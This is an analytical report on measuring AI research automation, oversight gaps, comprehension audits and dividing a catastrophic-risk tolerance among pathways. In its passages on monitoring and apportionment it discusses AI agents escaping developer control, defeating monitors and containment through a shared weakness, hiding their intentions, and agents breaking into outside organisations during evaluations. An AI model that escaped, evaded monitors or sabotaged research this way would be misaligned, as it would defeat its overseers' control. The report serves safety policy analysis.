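Published estimates don't narrow this range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the available figures. The computing power used to train models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress start at 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones, and go as high as 10 times. Assuming computing power grows 4.5 times a year and the square root rule holds, researchers would have to become 13 times as productive if algorithms improve 2.5 times a year, and 7 times as productive if they improve 10 times.

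The exponent is even harder to determine. It depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly assign research staff and computing power to teams and compare the results. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

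Algorithmic progress is also hard to observe directly. Researchers usually estimate it as the improvement in models that growth in computing power can't explain, so any error in the figures for computing power also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. Companies have published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, the period in which AI began to help with research.

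Researchers who write code faster may end up waiting on other steps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human review of code had become the constraint. Under Amdahl's law, if writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, a 100-hour project still takes 55 hours.

### What the companies have measured

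Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

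Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If they overstated Claude's role, the true share would be lower, but they would have to overstate it greatly to make a negligible change look like a rise of more than 25 percentage points.

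The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads once took 26% of the time, and Claude now finishes it instantly while everything else takes as long as before, the work overall would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. It could be smaller if agents do many tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

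OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days' work for each day of human research, and it has also reported the agents' success rates and how often people have to step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long. The three-to-one ratio therefore includes work that needed human help, and some of the human time was spent giving that help.

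OpenAI also tracks spending on coding agents. Its median researcher's spending was near zero in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison describes. He guesses that the jump after late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

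OpenAI's spending on AI agents shows that it thinks they are worth paying for. Economists can use spending to estimate how much each input contributes, because a company that spends sensibly won't keep buying something that adds little. But this requires knowing what share of the research budget goes to running agents, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that.

Productivity surveys give the widest range of estimates. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that earlier AI tools made experienced software developers less productive. A fourfold gain would speed up total progress by 1.5 times with equal shares and the square root rule, or by 2.5 times if algorithmic progress rose in proportion to labour. The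 same survey answer could therefore put a company below or above a threshold of 2, depending on which assumption it used.

The survey answers may be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that its survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR repeated these criticisms in an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

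Tests on a fixed research problem don't rely on opinions. For one such test in July 2026, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. It estimated with both methods that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. It then had six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, the AI agents made only small contributions.

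These agents may have had fewer easy improvements left to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows down once those apples are picked. A company that measured only the first month would overestimate the lasting speed-up.

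In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by July, and Anthropic announced in November that it had met it. People with much of the same information therefore disagreed about the date by several months, which could be longer than it takes to build a new generation of models.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

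A one-time doubling is less worrying than a feedback loop in which each improvement causes a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
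- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. Below 1, the gains get smaller and eventually fade.

For the first link, they assume that algorithms and research effort both triple each year, which gives a strength of 1. For the third link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Making algorithms 10% more efficient has historically corresponded to a gain of about 0.6 points. With these values, the acceleration sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

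They had almost no evidence for the second link, so they made a rough estimate from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' productivity. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported were real and spread over those 16 points, each point would correspond to a gain of about 9%. A 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further improvement of about 5.6%, then one of about 3%, and so on, adding up to roughly 23% in total.

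On this estimate, the loop helps but doesn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would strengthen their conclusion. If the real gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%.

Other assumptions lower the threshold. The highest published estimate is that algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year, rather than 3 times. If research effort still triples, the first link is about twice as strong and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster, because companies now run so many agents, and that would raise the threshold again.

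The value of a point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those points would be worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of them described their calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

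An acceleration that sustains itself for a while could still stop. If training a model has two equally expensive stages and AI can improve only one, those improvements can at most halve the cost. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, where it can easily check its results, without improving nearly as much at tasks that are harder to check. Progress on the measures companies watch most closely would then accelerate, but some dangers might not arrive any sooner.

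Better models earn more and attract investment, which pays for more chips. This could strengthen the loop by making computing power grow faster than the past rate assumed in the simple arithmetic. Power shortages or opposition to data centres could instead slow that growth. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029.

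*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average, and in this model improvements compound when the feedback from AI is stronger than the increasing difficulty of further research. Compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and progress can also be very fast without it, for example because a company buys many more chips. A threshold based on visible acceleration could therefore be reached too late, or for a reason that has little to do with AI improving itself.

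### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of 14 metrics because they worry that AI could do a growing share of the research while people become less able to check it. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the oversight of research. Several cover more than one of these areas, so the table groups each by its main use.

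| Main use | Metric | What it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Tests of AI research skills | How well AI replicates papers, writes code or picks research ideas |
| Extent | Comparison trials | The results of AI alone, people alone, and people working with AI |
| Extent | Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours, according to tracking software |
| Extent | Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers |
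| Extent | Use of computing power | How much goes to each research activity |
| Extent | Capital share | Spending on computing power as a share of all research spending |
| Pace | Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given test score |
| Pace | Staff surveys | Productivity gains that researchers report, by team and task |
| Oversight | Staged subversion | How often a company's monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research |
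| Oversight | Misalignment tests | Whether models tend to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
| Oversight | High-stakes decisions | AI's role in setting priorities, starting training runs and releasing models |
| Oversight | Defect reviews | The share of AI's work that proves faulty, by how closely people checked it |
| Oversight | Subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts to undermine research |
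| Oversight | Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval |

No single metric is enough. Headcount might fall because AI has replaced researchers or because the company has run short of money. It might also keep rising while AI does more of the work. Staff at the leading companies grew by 2 to 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Capital share could rise simply because a company trains larger models. Chan and colleagues would worry more about a combination, such as AI taking a larger role in important decisions while defects in its work increase.

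They use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team needs to check 1,000 changes a week and checks 900, leaving a gap of 100. If agents then raise the number that need checking to 3,000 and better tools let the team check 2,000, the team checks more than twice as many changes as before, but the gap grows to 1,000.

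Chan and colleagues distinguish the ability to oversee research from the oversight that takes place, because a company with good monitoring tools might not use them. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, producing detailed logs and making fewer mistakes than people do. It could widen the gap if agents produce more than anyone can review, or if researchers lose the practical knowledge they need to spot a fault. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since training the next model might lead to a larger jump in capability.

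Anthropic reported in September that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or at least 21,000. Anthropic's systems also flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones reach a person. That could be enough human review if the other transcripts are harmless, but the figures don't include the number of serious cases the monitors miss. Testing the monitors with staged subversion attempts would help estimate that number.

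Companies could start collecting many of these metrics fairly easily, including permission lists and the use of AI in important decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive ones and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. According to Raj, the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let into the company will also monitor key metrics.

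### Whether faster research means more danger

In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), 14 ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk from AI, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Even if the 25 were a random sample of the field, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 76%. The survey is better evidence that experts take the danger seriously than of how likely it is.

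The researchers were also sceptical that anyone could define a good red line for automated research. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk", meaning the risk of extreme, runaway self-improvement. A company can count how many tasks AI leads, but that count may have little to do with whether a runaway process is about to begin. The feedback strength in Cunningham and colleagues' model is much more closely related to this risk, but it is also the quantity for which they had the least data.

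The main reason to expect danger, according to Anthropic, is that safeguards would have less time to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues agree that sudden jumps in ability would leave less time to prepare for misaligned AI. They add that a company or government with a small lead could quickly gain a very large lead.

People who are less worried point out that AI also speeds up safety research. An accelerating company could develop monitoring tools sooner, and agents can watch other agents around the clock, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff. The Next Web reports that AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on one safety research task, compared with 23% for two human researchers. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all of Anthropic's AI research but about 12% of the computing power for the research that AI carried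 out. Safety researchers there may therefore be relatively quick to use agents, though Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a lab's focus on safety.

How much AI helps safety work keep up with dangerous abilities depends on which parts of that work it can speed up. Suppose a safeguard takes four months of research and four months of outside review. If AI makes the research four times as fast but doesn't speed up the review, the safeguard takes five months instead of eight. Safety work is then 1.6 times as fast, so it still falls behind if dangerous abilities arrive twice as fast.

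Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because it is harder to measure. The task on which agents beat two people suited them unusually well because it had a score. Research into whether a model is hiding its intentions has no equally reliable score, and a model that learned to hide them better might make the research look successful. Companies could test whether safety research is harder to accelerate by giving safety and capabilities teams the same surveys and skill tests, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and comparing the gains.

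Companies also need to decide what result would make them act. Anthropic and OpenAI have written thresholds for the acceleration of research, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has set limits on the metrics it now reports. Anthropic's index would not by itself trigger any action, whether Claude led 26%, 50% or 90% of the company's research.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the research. At the "leads" level of Anthropic's index, a person supervises the work and approves the results, but doesn't have to understand them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that his human colleagues were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership of model-driven research". Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding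 faults. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments are an imperfect sign of how much attention reviewers pay, but the trend is consistent with Selsam's account.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model. They study it without telling the team, then schedule a meeting too soon for anyone to fill large gaps in their knowledge. As in a thesis defence, the team has to explain the design, how the work behaves and what the results mean, without using AI to answer. At least one person must be able to explain each important part. The team does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows.

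A team could pass, pass with conditions, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause work on that contribution and the release of any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Teams could appeal, and a failure wouldn't count against anyone in a performance review.

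Auditors could examine a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If the responsible people don't understand 25% of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate is 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A company that passes all 17 audits could still have a failure rate of about 16%.

An audit of this kind tests for loss of human understanding far more directly than a measure of speed, and the company would have to act on the result. But Bodkin and colleagues don't estimate how much a given failure rate raises the chance of a catastrophe. A team might misunderstand a part of the training software that never causes harm, or understand each piece of its work while the company as a whole moves too fast to notice how the pieces fit together. Auditors would also need to know the work nearly as well as the people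 who did it, and keep learning as agents changed it.

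## Whether a tolerance for catastrophe can be divided among pathways and intermediate states

An auditor may find that a team doesn't understand 5% of its work, and a company may find that its agents escape once a year. Whether either figure is too high depends on how much total risk of catastrophe people will accept and how much of it may come from that source. Safety engineers call dividing up the total *apportionment*. Supporters argue that without it, many risks that each look small can add up to one that nobody would have accepted. Sceptics reply that nobody can list every pathway to catastrophe and that no company controls the total.

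### The numbers people have proposed

Few people have put a number on the catastrophic risk they would accept from AI, and most of those numbers are illustrative. They range from 10% a year, in Campos and colleagues' example about critical infrastructure, to 1 in 10 million a year, in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

Other industries have more practice setting limits for individual sources of risk. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares AI with oil refining and spaceflight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the article as the engineer's own view. The engineer estimates, very roughly, that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one source. In aviation, *AC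 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the FAA, the American regulator, sets a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour for each type of system failure that would be catastrophic.

| Limit | What it applies to | Who proposed or uses it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | A language model helping someone damage critical infrastructure | Campos and colleagues | Example of the format |
| 1% a year | More than $500 million in damage | Campos and colleagues | Fictional example |
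| 1 in 10 million a year | One model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths | Buhl and colleagues | Example within the range other regulators accept |
| 3 in a million, once | A nuclear test igniting the atmosphere | Arthur Compton, in a story that may be apocryphal | His condition for staying in the project |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | One death from a single source of risk | US oil and gas companies, according to MIRI | Close to the average American's risk of dying in a car crash |
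| 1 in 270 per mission | Death of the crew | NASA, according to MIRI | Everyone involved knows the risk and thinks the work is worth it |
| 1 in 10,000 per launch | Debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket | US launch regulators, according to Koessler and colleagues | Replaced three separate limits |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour | One catastrophic type of system failure | FAA | A share of a larger total |

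These limits are hard to compare because their units differ. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit into one catastrophic failure per 114,155 years of continuous flying. If fifty AI models are in use, a yearly limit on each model can allow fifty times as much total risk as the same limit on the whole industry.

The severity of the harm matters even more. The engineer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death at a refinery but would not accept the same chance of poisoning nearby cities. If a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it would equal the yearly chance of the catastrophe. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow everyone on Earth to face a risk at the boundary of what British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable, and a hundred times the 1 in a million that many regulators use for individuals. If the catastrophe killed a million people instead,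 the same limit would give the average person a yearly risk of about 1 in 80 million. So a limit of 1 in 10,000 could be reckless or fairly strict, depending on the end state.

NASA's figure is a poor precedent for either case, because astronauts volunteer and the public would not be volunteering for AI risk. Setting a limit also doesn't ensure that it is met. The engineer estimates that the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%, more than twice the figure NASA set.

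Even a limit of 1 in 10,000 might be impossible to meet. The engineer starts from the median AI expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI in a 2023 survey, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. That estimate covers the whole field, not one project's yearly risk. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, this leaves a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. Someone who thinks the starting risk is 1 in 10,000 would find the same limit easy to meet.

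### How aviation divided its target

Aviation has the clearest example of apportionment. According to the FAA, British regulators worked out the division for Concorde in the 1960s:

- Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
- About 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so these systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.
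- An aircraft has at most 100 types of system failure that could be catastrophic, so each may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

The regulators added the last step because it was onerous to check that all hazards together stayed under the limit. With a separate limit for each failure, the engineers responsible for the brakes can do their analysis without waiting for those responsible for the flight controls. But the figure of a hundred failures was an assumption, and *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, describes it as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such failures could meet every individual limit and still have three times the total risk allowed.

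The FAA has kept this division, with the numbers from the Concorde programme, because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the numbers as targets for the accident rate, and an aircraft that meets them on paper still doesn't pass if experience shows that the failure can happen. AI has no service record that could correct a bad division in this way.

Aviation regulators also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. When a catastrophe requires two failures and one could go unnoticed for several flights, the FAA limits the probability of each. The chance that the hidden failure is present should not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure should not exceed about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Together these limits would allow a probability of 1 in 100 million per flight hour, so the combination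 must also meet the limit of 1 in a billion.

A similar rule would be useful for AI. A regulator could cap both the chance of an escape and the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe, so that a developer with frequent escapes couldn't comply just by claiming that escapes are harmless.

### A worked division for AI

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year. There are four pathways to catastrophe and five developers, each releasing three models a year. Dividing the total equally gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 shares, so each release may carry a 1 in 600,000 chance of catastrophe along each pathway.

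For the loss-of-control pathway, let the intermediate state be a model escaping its developer's control. The limit on escapes is the share divided by the conditional probability of catastrophe:

| Chance that an escape leads to catastrophe | Escapes allowed per release | Escapes allowed across all 15 releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 60,000 | One in 4,000 years |
| 1% | 1 in 6,000 | One in 400 years |
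| 0.1% | 1 in 600 | One in 40 years |

Dividing the tolerance is easy. The uncertainty comes in at the last step, where differences in the conditional probability change the limit a hundredfold between the first row and the last.

Developers also couldn't check the stricter limits by counting escapes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 release in 60,000 leads to an escape, they would need about 180,000 releases without an escape, which would take 12,000 years at 15 releases a year. They would instead have to estimate the probability of an escape from other rates, such as how often models try to escape and how often monitoring stops them.

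The calculation can also start from how often escapes happen. If one release in ten led to an escape, the industry would stay within this share only if fewer than 1 escape in 60,000 ended in catastrophe. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during evaluations in the summer of 2026, so escapes, loosely defined, may already be about that common. Such break-ins are probably much less dangerous than a full escape, but a developer would still need to argue that at most one in tens of thousands would end in catastrophe.

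### Pathways nobody has listed

Splitting the tolerance equally among four pathways leaves none for a fifth. Caputo and colleagues expect rapidly improving AI to pose risks that people don't currently anticipate, so any list of pathways is probably incomplete.

Regulators could reserve part of the total tolerance for pathways they haven't thought of. The aviation division did something similar by giving aircraft systems only 10% of severe accidents and leaving 90% for all other causes. The 10% came from accident records, but an AI regulator would have to guess how much to reserve. If the regulator reserved 20% and the unknown pathways carried twice the entire tolerance, the total risk would be far too high even if every known pathway stayed within its limit.

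A well-chosen intermediate state can reduce the need to reserve part of the tolerance for unknown pathways, as core damage does for reactors. A limit on escapes might cover several kinds of loss of control, including some that nobody has thought of, but it wouldn't cover misuse.

A regulator doesn't have to give every pathway the same share either. This is one possible division of the same 1 in 10,000, again with invented numbers:

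| Pathway | Share of the total | Limit per year | Limit per release, at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40% | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 375,000 |
| Biological weapons | 25% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| A small group seizing power | 5% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| Reserve for unknown pathways | 20% | 1 in 50,000 | Not given out |

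Unequal shares make sense if some risks are much harder to reduce than others. If developers can easily block most help with cyberattacks but have no reliable way to prevent loss of control, a strict limit on the first leaves more of the total tolerance for the second. But this allows the most risk from the danger that developers understand least, and it gives companies a reason to exaggerate how hard their worst risks are to reduce.

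Another option is to set a single limit for all pathways and let each developer decide how to divide it. American regulators did this for rocket launches, replacing a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. The change simplified licensing. According to Koessler and colleagues, a limit that covers fewer scenarios should generally be stricter, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk.

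A combined limit works best when the estimates for each hazard are about equally reliable. An AI developer could meet such a limit by assuming a very low chance of loss of control, which is the hardest estimate to refute, and letting misuse risk take up the rest. For now, separate limits for each hazard would probably be safer.

### Shared causes

Another objection is that the pathways and developers aren't independent. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, so a flaw in one company's models may exist in everyone's.

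A tolerance can be divided among pathways even if they are not independent, because the shares add up to an upper limit on the total either way. If two events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is never more than 2 in 100, however closely they are linked. If they always happen together, it is only 1 in 100.

Shared causes lead to much larger errors within a single share of the tolerance, where developers multiply probabilities together. Suppose monitoring misses 1 escape attempt in 100 and the barriers around the model fail equally often. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 1 attempt in 10,000. But if a model can use its knowledge of the company's security code to defeat both at once in 1 attempt in 500, the real failure rate is at least twenty times higher, and a developer that assumed independence would wrongly believe it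 was well within its share.

Shared causes can also raise the conditional probability, because a response team that could contain one escaped model might not manage three at once.

The FAA requires engineers to check whether failures are independent. They look for parts close enough together to damage each other, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and design, manufacturing or maintenance errors that could affect several parts. If they can't show that two failures are independent, they must count them as one, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, an AI developer couldn't count monitoring and containment as two protections if the monitor was a copy of the model it was watching.

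Engineers check for accidents, though, and the FAA's definition of an external event leaves out sabotage. A model trying to escape would look for a single weakness that defeats several safeguards, so safeguards that fail independently in accidents such as bird strikes might not do so against the model.

### More developers and more releases

If the number of developers doubled from five to ten and each released twice as many models, but the limit for each release stayed at 1 in 600,000 per pathway, the total risk would rise to 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the tolerance. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, the limit would have to fall to 1 in 2.4 million per pathway.

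Aviation avoids this problem by accepting more accidents as traffic grows. Its limits are per flight hour, so if aircraft systems caused one catastrophe every 10 million hours, there would be five such crashes a year when airlines flew 50 million hours and ten when they flew 100 million. Passengers may reasonably accept this because each still faces the same risk per flight. But a catastrophe that permanently ends human control can happen only once, so the limit that matters is on the total risk, however many models companies release.

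The total also grows with time. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century.

Regulators could recalculate the shares each year, but existing developers would then lose part of their share whenever a competitor entered the market. They could also limit the number of releases, or let developers trade shares as power companies trade pollution permits. A careful company could then sell the part of its share it didn't need, but trading would only work if someone could measure each company's risk well enough to stop it from selling a share it was secretly using.

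Releases may not be the right thing to count either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and a model used only inside a company can still escape or sabotage research. Each release's share of the tolerance also has to cover the model for as long as people use it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A limit on harm within 12 months of release would miss harm from a weapon finished in the third year.

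### Marginal and absolute risk

Developers often judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, rather than by its absolute risk, which is the total. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, as with cyberattacks, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for every cyberattack in the world. They would express it as an amount of harm instead of a percentage, because the same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

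For dangers that wouldn't exist without AI, such as rogue AI systems, the baseline without AI is zero, so the two measures are the same. They differ again if the baseline includes other companies' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

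Marginal risk can't be used to divide a total. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist needs only one of them. Together, the models raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. If any one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another and the risk would stay the same. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, and the five marginal risks add up to zero even though the models together add a risk of 1 in 10,000.

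A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring the combined increase in risk against a world without the five models and dividing it among the companies. If the companies had arrived one after another, the first would have added the whole risk and the other four nothing. Averaging over every possible order of arrival makes each company responsible for a fifth of the risk, or 1 in 50,000. Economists call this average the Shapley value. Unlike marginal risks measured against competitors, these shares always add up to the total.

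Marginal risk has a precedent in European transport, where the GAMAB rule (named for its French initials) requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The rule is reasonable for railways because people know how safe existing railways are and have accepted that level of risk. But an AI developer may be comparing its model with a competitor's model released a few months earlier, whose risk nobody has measured or accepted. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such shifting baselines can hide the "risk creep" that also worries the Frontier Model Forum.

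Koessler and colleagues describe an even worse version, in which developers include the models they expect competitors to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do so.

### What one company can do about the total

Anthropic makes a different argument against setting a separate risk limit for each company. Its earlier policies promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this approach in 2026 because the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

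The arithmetic supports the first half of this argument. Under the invented division, each of five developers has a yearly share of 1 in 50,000. If four stay within their shares and the fifth exceeds its share a hundredfold, the total is about 1 in 480. If the four careful developers shut down, the total only falls to 1 in 500, which is still far above 1 in 10,000.

It doesn't follow that a company should continue without a limit of its own. A developer that adds a risk of 1 in 50,000 lowers the total risk by staying in business if its example, research and lobbying reduce the reckless developer's risk by more than 1%. A developer that adds 1 in 1,000 would have to cut the reckless developer's risk by more than half. The argument therefore gets weaker as a company's own absolute risk rises, and a company can't know how strong its case is without estimating that risk. Every developer could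 also make the same argument about the others.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to analyse the remaining absolute risk for each threat, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. If it decides to proceed partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, and absolute risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. These rules make the company's reasoning visible, but none sets a level of absolute risk at which it would have to stop.

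An apportioned limit would therefore have to bind every major developer to keep total risk down. This supports having a regulator more than it counts against apportionment, since airlines didn't set their own share of the accident rate either.

### Who would set the total

If governments and the public are to set the total, they could start, as Caputo and colleagues suggest, with surveys of the people affected or studies of the risks people already accept in daily life. The studies would be an unreliable guide to how much catastrophic risk people would accept, because drivers, for example, accept a danger to a few people at a time in exchange for a benefit they receive themselves.

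National regulators would also be setting a risk limit for people in other countries. AI companies offer their services worldwide, and a pathogen or an escaped model would spread across borders. If ten countries each accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a global catastrophe from their own developers, the world would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. Governments would have to divide a global limit among themselves before any of them could divide its share among companies.

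No developer or regulator appears to have published a division like this for AI. They would first need a total to divide, which the main company policies, the EU Code and California's law all lack. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. Caputo and colleagues write that working out how much each system contributes to the overall risk remains an unsolved challenge.

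Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own tolerances until regulators do, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. If five developers each reported accepting a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000, and governments could decide whether that was too high.

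## Whether intermediate metrics predict catastrophe

A developer that reports accepting a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe has to work that figure out from things it can measure, such as test scores and the share of escape attempts its monitoring stops. Critics of these intermediate metrics doubt that it can, but they disagree about how the metrics mislead. Some researchers writing for MIRI think they make AI look safer than it is, while people who doubt that AI is close to causing a catastrophe think they make ordinary security failures look like steps towards one.

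### An unknown conditional probability

Suppose a company has good evidence that its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping in a given year. If one analyst thinks an escape would end in catastrophe 1% of the time and another thinks 50%, they will estimate the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000 respectively. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, the first estimate is a tenth of it and the second is five times it.

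Forecasters disagree widely about how likely extreme events are. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about four such events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress was three or even ten times faster, both groups gave much higher probabilities, but the gap remained.

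The groups disagreed partly about what the intermediate state meant. The experts mostly took a tripling to imply artificial general intelligence and expected huge changes to follow. The superforecasters were split on that and expected technical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The groups were small, and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

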